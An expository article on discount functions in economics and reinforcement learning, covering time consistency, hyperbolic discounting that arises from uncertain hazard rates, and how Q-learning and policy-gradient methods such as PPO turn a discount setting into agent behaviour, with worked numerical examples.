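# Which discount structures AI agents acquire during training

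## Discount functions and time consistency

A discount structure is the rule that determines how much less an agent values a reward the later it comes. Any agent that can choose between a small gain now and a larger one later has such a rule, even if it weighs all dates equally. Economists use discount rules to model saving and borrowing, psychologists estimate them from the choices of people and animals, and computer scientists write them into the software that trains artificial agents. The rule that designers write down for an artificial agent can differ from the rule its behaviour follows after training.

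Much of the theory of discount rules concerns time consistency. An agent is time-consistent if the plan it ranks best now still ranks best when the time comes to carry it out. Some rules guarantee this, while others make it fail in predictable ways.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. An episode is the stretch of activity over which training adds up reward, such as one game or one attempt at a task. The value function V(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state s onward, and the Q-function Q(s, a) is the same total if the agent takes action a first.

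Adding up the whole future afresh at every step would be far too slow. The standard algorithms rely on a shortcut, the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of one state through the value of the next. For the best policy in an environment without chance, it reads

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ V(s′) ],

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that follows and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Q-learning, one of the basic algorithms, turns this into a learning rule: after each step it nudges the estimate of Q(s, a) toward the reward just received plus γ times the best Q-value available in the next state. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, a γ below 1 keeps endless sums of reward finite. It also makes each Bellman update shrink the differences between candidate value functions, so that repeated updates settle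 on a single answer.

### Three discount functions

The Bellman equation multiplies a reward by γ once for every step of delay. That is exponential discounting. If d(t) stands for the weight on a reward after delay t, with d(0) = 1, then

d(t) = γ^t.

An exponential discounter reduces a reward's value by the same proportion, 1 − γ, for each further step of delay. It largely ignores rewards beyond its effective horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. A common justification for exponential discounting is that the agent has a constant 1 − γ chance at each step of not surviving to receive later rewards.

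Hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists favour because it fits human and animal choices better, uses

d(t) = 1/(1 + kt),

where a larger k means less patience. The curve falls steeply at first and slowly later. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, give a feel for how much the slope changes. With k = 1, the first step of delay halves a reward's weight, while the tenth leaves 10/11 of what remained. The weights also add up to infinity over an endless future, so theorists who work with this function usually restrict themselves to environments that end, or in which rewards dwindle.

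Economists often replace the hyperbola with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which is easier to calculate with. Phelps and Pollak proposed the function in 1968 for weighing the interests of successive generations, and Laibson applied it to a single person in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997). Its values are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, with β and δ (beta and delta) both below 1. Everything that is not immediate is multiplied once by β and discounted exponentially by a factor of δ per period.

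### A preference reversal in numbers

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada et al., 2019) illustrates the difference with a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million now, but many of the same people would wait the extra day if the choice were between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366 days.

A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 per day does this. It values today's million at the full $1,000,000 and tomorrow's $1.1 million at 1,100,000/1.2, or about $917,000, so it takes the million. When the sooner payment is a year away, the agent values it at 1,000,000/74, or about $13,514, and the later one at 1,100,000/74.2, or about $14,825, so it prefers to wait. The two payments are worth the same, $500,000, when the sooner one is five days away (1,000,000/2 and 1,100,000/2.2), and after that the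 agent prefers the smaller payment.

No exponential discounter can do this. At any distance t, it compares γ^t × 1,000,000 with γ^(t+1) × 1,100,000. The factor γ^t cancels, leaving 1 to compare with 1.1γ. The agent therefore waits at every distance if γ is above about 0.909 and never waits if γ is below that. The same cancellation works for any pair of amounts and any gap between them. The table gives the value of the later payment divided by the value of the sooner one. The agent waits when this ratio is above 1.

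| Days until the sooner payment | 0 | 5 | 30 | 365 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 1.045 | 1.045 | 1.045 | 1.045 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.90 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 0.917 | 1.000 | 1.069 | 1.097 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.6, δ = 0.99 | 0.653 | 1.089 | 1.089 | 1.089 |

The quasi-hyperbolic agent reverses its preference only when the sooner payment becomes immediate. A hyperbolic agent need not reverse its preference on every pair of payments. With k below 0.1, it would wait for the $1.1 million however far off the two payments are, so an experiment that offers only this pair could not distinguish it from a patient exponential discounter.

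### Which rules are consistent

The example assumes that the agent measures delay afresh from the moment of each decision. Its result depends more on that assumption than on the shape of the discount curve.

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956) distinguishes weights that depend on a date from weights that depend on how far away the date is. Strotz's example is a glass of champagne on 26 September, which might get a special weight because that date is a birthday, or a low weight because it is far off. The first weight stays the same as September approaches, whereas the second changes. Delay-based discounting uses the second kind of weight, and the agent applies d(0), d(1), d(2) and so on afresh at every decision. Start-based discounting sets the weights by the time since the episode began, so they do not change as the agent moves through it.

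Strotz proved that exponential discounting is the only delay-based rule under which an agent that keeps reconsidering its plan will always stick to it. The agent's ranking of plans depends only on the relative weights of different dates, since doubling every weight leaves the ranking unchanged. At time 0, a delay-based agent gives date t the weight d(t), and at time 1 it gives the same date the weight d(t − 1). The agent will stick to every plan only if the new weights are proportional to the old ones. The ratio d(t)/d(t − 1) must therefore be the same for all t, and with d(0) = 1 this implies d(t) = γ^t.

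Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, found the condition for the general case, in which the weights may change with the agent's age in any way at all. Write d_k(t) for the weight that the agent, when it stands at time k, gives to a reward arriving at time t. The agent is time-consistent in every possible environment if and only if, for each k, there is a constant α_k such that

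d_k(t) = α_k d_1(t) for all t ≥ k.

An agent is time consistent if and only if the discount weights it uses at any later time are a rescaled copy of its weights at time 1. Rescaling is sufficient because it never changes which plan is best. To show that it is also necessary, Lattimore and Hutter give the agent a choice between two rewards at different dates, sized so that the agent is indifferent at time 1. A consistent agent must still be indifferent at time k, so the ratio of the two weights must be the same at both times. Repeating the argument for other pairs of dates fixes all the ratios.

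Any start-based rule passes this test with α_k = 1, because its weights never change, whether its curve is hyperbolic or drops abruptly to zero. For example, an agent is consistent if it counts all rewards equally until a known final date and ignores everything after it. An agent that always looks a constant number of steps ahead is inconsistent and can do very badly. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment where the agent can collect a prize once, and the longer the agent waits, the larger the prize: 1/2 at the first step, then 2/3, then 3/4, and so on toward 1. An agent that gives equal weight to this step and the next, and none to later steps, always prefers to collect at the next step, so it postpones forever and gets nothing. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 in the same environment waits twice and collects 3/4, because the discounted value of the prize peaks there.

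This is a worst case. Board-game programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead discount in the same way, and Lattimore and Hutter observe that this seems to cause serious problems only rarely, presumably because few games have rewards arranged like that. They also prove that an agent whose discount weights are nearly consistent over time loses little by its original standard, so rounding errors in γ do little harm.

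Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, makes the same point to fellow economists. A list of hyperbolic-looking weights produces no inconsistency if each weight belongs to a calendar date. Given the stranger's offer, a start-based agent with k = 0.2 initially prefers $1.1 million on day 366 to $1 million on day 365. It still does on day 365, because the weights on those two days are still 1/74 and 1/74.2. The agent effectively becomes more patient over time. After n days, its choices match those of a new hyperbolic discounter with k/(1 + kn) in place of k, which after a year is 0.0027 instead of 0.2. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), which built a range of discount functions into a planning agent, recommends a consistent rule of this type because its effective horizon grows.

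The drawback is that the start-based agent must track how much time has passed. Offered $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow, it takes the million on its first day but waits if it gets the same offer a year later. A policy that looks only at the current state cannot make both choices, so Moghimi and colleagues give their agents a separate policy for each time step.

*Time Consistency* (Halevy 2015) distinguishes three easily confused properties of preferences. Preferences are stationary if delaying both options equally never changes the choice. They are time-invariant if the agent's choice between payments at given delays from the present is the same on any date. They are time-consistent if the ranking of two dated payments stays the same as the dates approach. Any two of these properties imply the third. Asking about today versus tomorrow and about day 365 versus day 366 in a single sitting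 tests only stationarity. To conclude from the answers that the agent will later abandon its plan, one must also assume time invariance, meaning that the agent discounts by delay. The start-based hyperbolic agent would fail this test but still keep to its plan. Conversely, in Halevy's classroom experiments, about half of the students whose choices were inconsistent over time showed stationary preferences.

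### Naive, sophisticated and committed agents

An agent whose preferences will change can handle this in more than one way. Suppose that on day 365 the stranger will offer a choice between $1 million that day and $1.1 million on day 366, and that entering the deal costs $14,000 today. For an agent that discounts hyperbolically by delay, with k = 0.2, the deal is worth $14,825 today if the agent will wait for the larger sum and $13,514 if it will not.

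A naive agent does not foresee the change. It pays the $14,000 because it intends to wait, but on day 365 it takes the million. By the standard it used when it paid, it has lost $486.

A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do on day 365, sees that the deal is worth $13,514, and declines. If entry were free, it would accept, and it would pay up to $1,311 today for a contract that forced it to wait.

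A committed agent pays and sticks to its first plan. If it recalculated on day 365, it would prefer the $1 million, but it waits and collects $1.1 million on day 366.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) defines the three types formally, using "resolute" for committed, and illustrates them with a gym membership. Joining costs 1, exercising one step later costs 16, and the benefit of 30 comes a step after that. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 before joining, but after joining, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. The naive agent therefore joins and never exercises, the sophisticated agent does not join, and the committed agent joins and exercises.

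Skalse and Abate also prove that under exponential discounting all three types coincide with the ordinary optimal policy, which is why textbook reinforcement learning rarely needs the distinction. Under non-exponential discounting, "optimal" has no single meaning, and the Bellman shortcut generally fails. For example, under hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.2, an agent at time 0 weights the rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 by 1/1.2, 1/1.4 and 1/1.6. At step 1, it weights the same rewards by 1, 1/1.2 and 1/1.4. Dividing the first set of weights by the second gives 0.833, 0.857 and 0.875, so no single γ converts the value of the next state into its value at time 0.

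It is not obvious which type a designer should want. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, argue for sophistication because a plan fixed at the outset can become outdated in an unpredictable environment, and because an agent acting for a person should stay open to re-evaluation. This objection is weaker if the plan is a full policy with a response to every possible history, since a committed agent can then react to news and keeps only its discount weights fixed. Sophistication, however, may not determine a single policy. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent's successive selves as players in a game and look for a policy from which no self would want to depart. In the growing-prize example, the agent that looks two steps ahead has two such policies, one that collects at odd-numbered steps and gets 1/2 and another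 that collects at even-numbered steps and gets 2/3.

Sophisticated and committed agents both carry out their plans, even though their preferences shift over time. Following through on plans is therefore weak evidence of exponential discounting.

### Four places where a discount can sit

An AI agent may have a discount in its training objective, its learning algorithm, its choices and its statements, and these four discounts may differ.

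The training objective is the quantity that designers want training to increase, often the undiscounted sum of reward over an episode. This sum gives rewards a weight of one until the episode ends and zero afterwards, with time measured from the start of the episode. This weighting is time-consistent by Lattimore and Hutter's condition.

The learning algorithm has its own discount factor, γ, in the Bellman update. Economists treat a discount factor as a fact about a person's preferences, but according to *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026), the discount factor in reinforcement learning is mostly a setting chosen for computational convenience. A team that cares about the full score of a 10,000-step game may still train with γ = 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, because learning is more stable that way.

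An agent's revealed discounting is the discount function that best fits its choices, whatever produced them. Halevy cautions that many different thought processes can yield the same choices. Tannira and Bettencourt show that, to an outside observer, slower growth in a reward looks the same as faster discounting by the agent. In their example, an agent discounts exponentially at 5% per step, and a reward grows by a fixed amount each step. The agent waits until step 20 and then collects the reward. An observer who overlooked the reward's slowing percentage growth might think the agent had lost patience, although it had planned to collect at that step all along. Inferring what an agent values from its behaviour is no easier. Skalse and Abate prove that even when an agent's non-exponential discounting is known, unlimited observation generally leaves its rewards too uncertain to work out the best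 policy under exponential discounting.

Statements about time preference are harder to interpret when they come from a language model, which learns to continue text and then goes through further training. It can explain the hyperbolic formula, advise a saver to be patient or write the part of an impatient teenager, and each of these texts expresses a time preference. If someone asks it to choose between $1 million today and $1.1 million tomorrow, it will usually answer, but no money changes hands and it does not have to wait.

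## How uncertainty about risk produces a declining discount rate

The survival argument for exponential discounting assumes that the agent's chance of being lost at each step is constant and that the agent knows it. Peter Sozou's *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates* (1998) keeps the chance constant but assumes that the agent does not know it. The agent's discount rate then falls with delay, and for one simple choice of beliefs about the chance, its discount function is exactly the hyperbola 1/(1 + kt).

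### From a known hazard to an unknown one

Let S(t) be the probability that the agent survives to time t. An agent that cares only about its expected reward values a reward r at time t at S(t) × r, so its survival probability serves as its discount function. The same reasoning applies if the agent is safe but the reward may vanish. The hazard rate λ (lambda) is the chance of such a loss per unit of time. If the agent knows λ and it never changes, survival falls by the same proportion in each unit of time:

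S(t) = e^(−λt).

With γ = e^(−λ), this is γ^t. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a hazard of about 0.01 per step.

Now suppose that the hazard is still constant but the agent knows only how likely each value is. These initial beliefs are its prior, p(λ). Its survival probability is now an average of exponential curves, weighted by the prior:

S(t) = ∫ p(λ) e^(−λt) dλ.

An exponential prior, p(λ) = (1/k) e^(−λ/k), makes low hazards likelier than high ones and has an average hazard of k. As Fedus and colleagues recount, Sozou showed that it leads to the hyperbola:

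S(t) = (1/k) ∫ e^(−λ(t + 1/k)) dλ = (1/k) × 1/(t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt).

The constant k, which psychologists use as a measure of impatience, is here the average hazard that the agent expects. A uniform prior, which treats all hazards between 0 and k as equally likely, gives a different curve:

S(t) = (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt).

At long delays both curves approach 1/(kt). The table compares three agents that all expect an average hazard of 0.2 per day, so k is 0.2 for the exponential prior and 0.4 for the uniform one.

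| Delay in days | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known hazard | 0.819 | 0.368 | 0.135 | 0.002 | 0.000000002 |
| Uniform prior | 0.824 | 0.432 | 0.245 | 0.083 | 0.025 |
| Exponential prior | 0.833 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.143 | 0.048 |

The three agents value a reward almost equally when it is one day away, but when it is 100 days away, the certain agent gives it almost no value and the other two still give it some. To see why, suppose a reward survives each day with probability either 0.5 or 0.99, and the agent thinks these equally likely. The first day of delay reduces the reward's value by about 25%. The eleventh reduces the remaining value by only about 1%, because a reward that has lasted ten days almost certainly has the 0.99 survival probability.

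*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) uses a broader family of priors, the gamma distributions, which give S(t) = 1/(1 + t/β)^α. The plain hyperbola is the case α = 1. The paper shows that a constant reward that continues forever has a finite total value only if α is above 1. With the plain hyperbola, the agent gives so much credence to tiny hazards that the total is infinite.

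A hyperbolic curve is weak evidence that uncertainty about hazards produced it. *Microfoundations of Discounting* (2019) objects that theorists in this tradition choose the uncertainty that yields the curve they already want, and points to an older explanation that needs no uncertainty. Suppose an animal repeatedly makes the same kind of choice, with a fixed pause of 1/k between rounds, and maximizes its food per unit of time. A meal of size V after a delay t yields food at a rate of V/(t + 1/k), which is proportional to the hyperbolic form V/(1 + kt). A second objection is that the risk may be too small. Tannira and Bettencourt consider hazard the most important source of discounting, but note that mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those observed in people and animals. This second objection has less force for artificial agents, since a designer can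 make their episodes as risky as desired.

### Discounting without a discount factor

An agent may act as if it discounts future rewards even though nobody gave it a discount factor. Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, prove this for the simplest case, a constant risk of ending, which Derman had noted in 1970. If an episode ends with probability 1 − γ after every step, it reaches step n with probability γ^n. A reward at step n then adds γ^n times its size to the expected total. Maximizing the undiscounted sum of rewards in such episodes is therefore the same problem as maximizing the discounted sum in an endless one. With γ = 0.99, an episode lasts 100 steps on average, which is also the agent's effective horizon.

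This equivalence holds only for expected totals, and Ribera Borrell and colleagues caution that it may not carry over neatly to numerical training. It also requires that the agent's actions not affect when the episode ends. If an episode ends when a robot reaches its target, the ending depends on the robot's policy, and in general no fixed discount function can reproduce its effect.

Fedus and colleagues extend the equivalence to unknown hazards. The designer draws a hazard rate λ at random at the start of each episode, hides it from the agent, and lets the episode continue after each step with probability e^(−λ). If λ is exponentially distributed, every policy's expected undiscounted reward equals its expected hyperbolically discounted reward in the environment without the hazard.

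Suppose the stranger from the earlier example makes an offer at the start of such an episode, with one step per day and k = 0.2. Because the episode may end before a payment is due, the agent's expected payments equal the hyperbolic values calculated earlier. An agent that has learned the best policy for these episodes will therefore show the same hyperbolic pattern, even though its training objective gives a dollar received on day 366 the same weight as a dollar received today.

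An observer who fits a discount function to these choices will find k = 0.2 and may interpret it as a preference. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, explains that choices reveal only the combined effect of time preference and the chance of receiving the reward. If an agent also discounts exponentially for reasons other than risk, its observed discount rate at each date is that constant rate plus the hazard rate it expects at that date.

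Designers can also use the equivalence in the other direction, by training an agent with a hyperbolic discount to prepare it for hazards of unknown size. Fedus and colleagues do this in a test environment called Pathworld, where the agent trains without any hazard.

### Why updating keeps the agent consistent

An agent that is unsure of the risk it faces can sensibly take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, yet prefer $1.1 million on day 366 to $1 million on day 365. This does not mean it should switch to the $1 million when day 365 comes, because by then it has survived for a year, which is strong evidence that its hazard rate is low.

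Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, multiplies the prior probability of each hazard λ by e^(−λn), the chance of surviving n days under it. Starting from the exponential prior, the result is another exponential distribution, with mean k/(1 + kn) instead of k. The weight that a survivor gives to a reward t days further on is therefore

(1 + kn)/(1 + k(n + t)).

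The date of the reward, n + t, stays fixed as the agent approaches it. Only the numerator changes, and it is the same for all rewards. As time passes, every value therefore grows by the same factor and the ranking of the rewards stays the same, which is Lattimore and Hutter's condition for consistency. The updating agent makes the same choices as a hyperbolic discounter that measures delay from the start, so uncertainty about a constant hazard gives a reason to discount in that way.

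The table tracks the two payments, $1 million on day 365 and $1.1 million on day 366, as they approach. One agent updates its beliefs, while the other reapplies 1/(1 + 0.2t) each day.

| Day of valuation | Updating: $1 million | Updating: $1.1 million | Not updating: $1 million | Not updating: $1.1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $13,514 | $14,825 | $13,514 | $14,825 |
| 180 | $500,000 | $548,518 | $26,316 | $28,796 |
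| 360 | $986,486 | $1,082,210 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 365 | $1,000,000 | $1,097,035 | $1,000,000 | $916,667 |

The updating agent values the later payment at 1.097 times the sooner one on every day. The agent that does not update reverses its preference, as in the earlier example.

The result does not depend on the exponential prior. Halevy proves that a Bayesian agent facing any pattern of hazard, known or unknown, is time-consistent if and only if its own time preference, apart from the risk, is exponential. An agent with no time preference of its own meets this condition because its discounting is exponential with a rate of zero.

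In Halevy's example, one promise in five is worthless and the rest are completely reliable. A promise of $1.1 million tomorrow is then worth $880,000, so the agent takes $1 million in hand today. If both payments are a year away, both carry the same 20% risk, and the agent prefers the larger. When the $1 million is offered on day 365, the agent learns that the promise is reliable, so it has no reason to abandon its plan to wait another day.

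### Where reversals can come back

Halevy suggests that people may answer experimenters' questions using a hard-wired rule that they acquired in a world of unreliable promises and do not adjust to the situation at hand. A person who keeps applying such a rule as the dates approach behaves like the second agent in the table.

Artificial agents can be built with the same defect if their software restarts a fixed hyperbolic curve at each choice. Schultheis and colleagues avoid this by dividing the probability of surviving to each future date by the probability of having survived until now. Their agent must therefore track the time elapsed since the start, as must any agent that discounts hyperbolically from a fixed starting point.

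An agent trained on undiscounted reward should learn by trial and error, without doing the Bayesian calculation itself, that waiting is worthwhile when an offer comes on day 365. It meets such offers only in episodes that have lasted that long, and most of those episodes have low hazards. But to learn this, it must be able to tell a late offer from an early one. With k = 0.2, waiting one more day for $1.1 million instead of taking $1 million is worthwhile only after day 5. If the agent sees only the offer, and usually meets it on the first day, the best it can learn is to take the $1 million whenever the offer appears. It may then set out toward the later payment but switch to the sooner one when that is within reach.

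An agent also learns nothing about future risk by surviving if the hazard does not persist. Suppose that every new decision brings a new hazard drawn from the same prior. An agent that chose to wait on day 0, and unexpectedly gets to choose again on day 365, faces a new hazard averaging 0.2 and takes the million. Had it expected the second decision, it would have included the extra risk in its day 0 valuation. The later payment would then have been worth $12,387, less than the $13,514 for the million, and the agent would have favoured the million from the start.

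If the hazard is redrawn independently at every step, the discount curve is no longer hyperbolic. The average chance of surviving one step is 1/(1 + k), so the chance of surviving t steps is S(t) = (1/(1 + k))^t, which is exponential discounting with γ = 1/(1 + k). A hyperbolic curve therefore requires a hazard that persists from step to step, which a survivor can learn about.

### When the timing of a reward is uncertain

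Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, reject Sozou's model as an explanation of preference reversals. In an example they take from O'Donoghue and Rabin, people asked in February would rather do seven hours of tax work on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but they put the job off as 1 April approaches. In Sozou's model, the taxpayer's expected hazard falls as the deadline nears and the task remains, so Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that the taxpayer should become even more determined not to postpone. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because updating leaves the relative weights of the two dates unchanged, but they are right that the model predicts no reversal.

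In their own model, the hazard is constant and known, but the agent is unsure when a reward will arrive. A blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries are worth more but will probably ripen later, and either crop may ripen early. As days pass and neither crop ripens, the chance of early ripening shrinks. This reduces the expected value of waiting for the blackberries more, because they are worth more, so the raspberries become relatively more attractive.

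Suppose a bird is choosing whether to watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The raspberries are worth 1 and should ripen on day 10, while the blackberries are worth 1.2 and should ripen on day 15. For each crop, every earlier day has a 5% chance of being the day it ripens, and crows may strip either bush at a hazard of 0.1 per day. On day 0, the raspberries have an expected value of 0.50 and the blackberries 0.53, so the bird watches the blackberries. If nothing has ripened by day 4, both crops have an expected value of about 0.63. By day 8, the raspberries have the higher expected value, 0.83 compared with 0.75.

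Dasgupta and Maskin prove that the preference will switch in this direction, and only once, if the two options are equally good at some moment before the sooner date and two other conditions hold. At each moment, the larger reward must be no more likely to arrive early than the smaller one, but its size multiplied by its chance of arriving early must be greater. The switch may not occur if, for some stretch of time, only the smaller reward could arrive early, because waiting through that period without receiving it makes only the smaller reward less attractive.

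This reversal is time-consistent, because the bird profits from switching and would not want to bind itself on day 0 to stay with the blackberries. The behavior becomes inconsistent when an agent keeps the habit in a setting where rewards never come early. Dasgupta and Maskin assume that evolution adapted animals to typical uncertainty about timing, and that an animal can observe the size and usual date of a reward but not its chance of coming early. A trained agent could go wrong in the same way if delayed rewards often came early during training but never did afterwards.

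They test the idea against experiments by Rachlin and Green and by Ainslie, in which pigeons chose between a small early meal and a larger late one and could change their choice partway through. Pecking a separate key removed the option to switch. Many pigeons that first chose the larger meal switched to the smaller one, while few switched the other way. Hardly any used the disabling key at first, but over many rounds a large fraction of the birds that had kept switching learned to peck it and wait for the larger meal.

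## How training algorithms turn a discount setting into behaviour

The training algorithm can change how an agent discounts, just as a hazard in the environment can make an agent discount even when its objective includes no discounting. The same discount function leads to different choices depending on where the algorithm applies it.

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 at step 1 of an episode or wait and receive 1.8 at step 2. The designer wants hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, so d(1) = 1/2 and d(2) = 1/3. The smaller reward is worth 0.5 and the larger one 0.6 when measured from the start of the episode, but they are worth 1 and 0.9 when measured from step 1.

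### Three ways to train on the same choice

Q-learning can't use this discount function because its update contains a single γ, applied once per step. After enough training, the agent's Q-value is 1 for taking the reward and 1.8γ for waiting, so it waits if γ is above about 0.556. The agent discounts exponentially, so it is time-consistent whichever γ the designer picks.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Write π_θ(a|s) for the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, where θ stands for its adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. Let P_θ(τ) be the probability of a whole episode τ, and let G(τ) = d(0)r_0 + d(1)r_1 + d(2)r_2 + … be its weighted reward. Training aims to increase the average

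J(θ) = Σ_τ P_θ(τ) G(τ).

The gradient ∇J is the direction in which a small change to θ raises J fastest. Only P_θ depends on θ, and ∇P_θ = P_θ ∇log P_θ, so

∇J(θ) = E[ G(τ) ∇log P_θ(τ) ].

The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they do not depend on θ. Rewards that came before an action also drop out, because the action cannot affect them and their contribution averages to zero. This leaves

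∇J(θ) = E[ Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t) × Σ_{u≥t} d(u) r_u ].

Training makes each action more or less likely according to the weighted reward that followed it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the agent can estimate the policy gradient from sampled episodes, without a model of the environment.

The derivation does not depend on the shape of d, so the designer can use a hyperbola. At every decision, the weight on a reward at step u is d(u), with u counted from the start of the episode. If p is the probability of waiting in the example, then J = 0.5(1 − p) + 0.6p = 0.5 + 0.1p. Raising p always raises J, so the agent learns to wait. It follows the committed agent's plan without needing self-control, because it does not recalculate anything at step 1.

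The committed agent discounts rewards from the start of the episode, so it may need the current step number to choose its actions. Skalse and Abate prove that some environments have no committed policy that depends only on the current state, whereas naive and sophisticated policies that depend only on the state exist in every environment whose episodes have a maximum length. In those environments without such a committed policy, a network that doesn't receive the step number can learn only a compromise. On Atari games, the time-dependent policies of Moghimi and colleagues outperformed an earlier hyperbolic agent whose policy did not depend on time.

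The third method, used by the naive agent, is to recompute hyperbolic values at each step. At step 0 the agent values waiting at 0.6 and the smaller reward at 0.5, so it prefers to wait. At step 1 the values are 0.9 and 1, so it takes the smaller reward. The table shows the value of waiting divided by the value of taking the smaller reward.

| Method | Ratio at step 0 | Ratio at step 1 | Reward collected |
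| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.9 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.8 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Policy gradient, hyperbolic weights from the start | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.8 |
| Hyperbolic values recomputed at each step | 1.20 | 0.90 | 1 |

In *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, Ko and Huh (2026) identify multiplicative discount weights as the property that a Bellman-style recursion needs. If D(s, t) is the weight that an agent at time s gives to a reward at time t, the weights are multiplicative when D(s, t) = D(s, u) × D(u, t) for every time u between s and t.

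The committed agent's weights are multiplicative. At step 1, it weights a reward at step 2 by d(2)/d(1) = 2/3, and multiplying this by the first step's weight of 1/2 gives the original 1/3. The recursion still works for this agent, but with a different factor at each step. The naive agent uses 1/2 at both steps, which gives 1/4 instead of 1/3, so its weights are not multiplicative.

Training a sophisticated agent requires a different algorithm. Lesmana and Pun propose backward policy iteration, which works from the last decision of an episode to the first, improving each one while holding the later ones fixed. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) aims at the same kind of plan in continuous time, where it describes progress so far as very limited.

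A programmer could also produce a sophisticated agent by accident. Suppose the policy-gradient code weights later rewards by d(u − t), where u − t is the delay from the current decision, instead of by d(u). At step 1 the update then compares 1 with 0.9 and makes waiting less likely. If each decision has its own parameters, training tends to settle on the sophisticated agent's policy, in which every action is best by delay-based weights, given the actions that will follow. Most practical policy-gradient software makes this substitution, although with exponential weights.

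### The missing factor in actor-critic methods

Many policy-gradient programs are actor-critic methods. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned value function that helps to judge the actor's choices. With exponential discounting, d(u) = γ^t × γ^(u−t), and the gradient becomes

∇J(θ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t) Q(s_t, a_t) ].

The discount appears both inside Q, which discounts rewards from step t onward, and in the outer factor γ^t. With γ = 0.99, the outer factor shrinks the update for step 500 to 0.7% of what it would otherwise be.

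Programmers usually omit the outer factor. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including the widely used proximal policy optimization (PPO). All eight omitted the factor, and only one of the eight accompanying papers drew attention to this.

Omitting the outer factor changes the role of γ. With the factor and γ = 0.99, training largely neglects what happens after the first few hundred steps. Without it, the effective horizon moves with the agent, so at step 500 the agent learns to act mainly for the rewards of steps 500 to 600.

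Nota and Thomas prove that the shortened update need not be the gradient of any objective. In their example, an agent earns a reward of 1 only if it chooses correctly at two successive steps. Let p and q be the probabilities of choosing correctly at the first and second steps. The shortened update increases p at rate γq, because the reward is one step away, and increases q at rate p. If these rates were the partial derivatives of a single smooth function, the derivative of γq with respect to q, which is γ, would have to equal the derivative of p with respect to p, which is 1, so no such function exists unless γ = 1.

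Nota and Thomas also construct a case in which the update leads to the worst possible policy. The agent has one parameter for all states and chooses between two actions. Always choosing the good action yields rewards of +1, −2 and +100, while always choosing the bad one yields −1, +2 and −100. With γ = 0, the first decision pushes the parameter toward the good action, but the second pushes it toward the bad one twice as hard. The agent therefore learns to choose the bad action, which is worst whether one counts only the first reward or all three. They chose γ = 0 for simplicity, but similar examples are possible with γ = 0.99 or higher if the task is long.

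These examples show what can happen but not how common it is. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* that if the policy has separate parameters for each state and every state can be a starting state, the shortened update still reaches the best discounted value. It may do so faster or slower than the correct update, depending on the environment. For more general policies, they bound the error in the update's direction and show that the bound shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ.

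### Why the mismatch often helps

If the true goal is instead the undiscounted sum of rewards, the outer factor should be 1, so leaving it out is correct and the critic's γ can be seen as the mistake. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) treats total reward as the goal and the discounted gradient as an approximation to the gradient of total reward.

In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) tested both views by training PPO on simulated robots. They first set the undiscounted sum of rewards as the goal and tried five values of γ in the critic, from 0.95 to 1. The best value was always below 1, even though any such value biases the critic.

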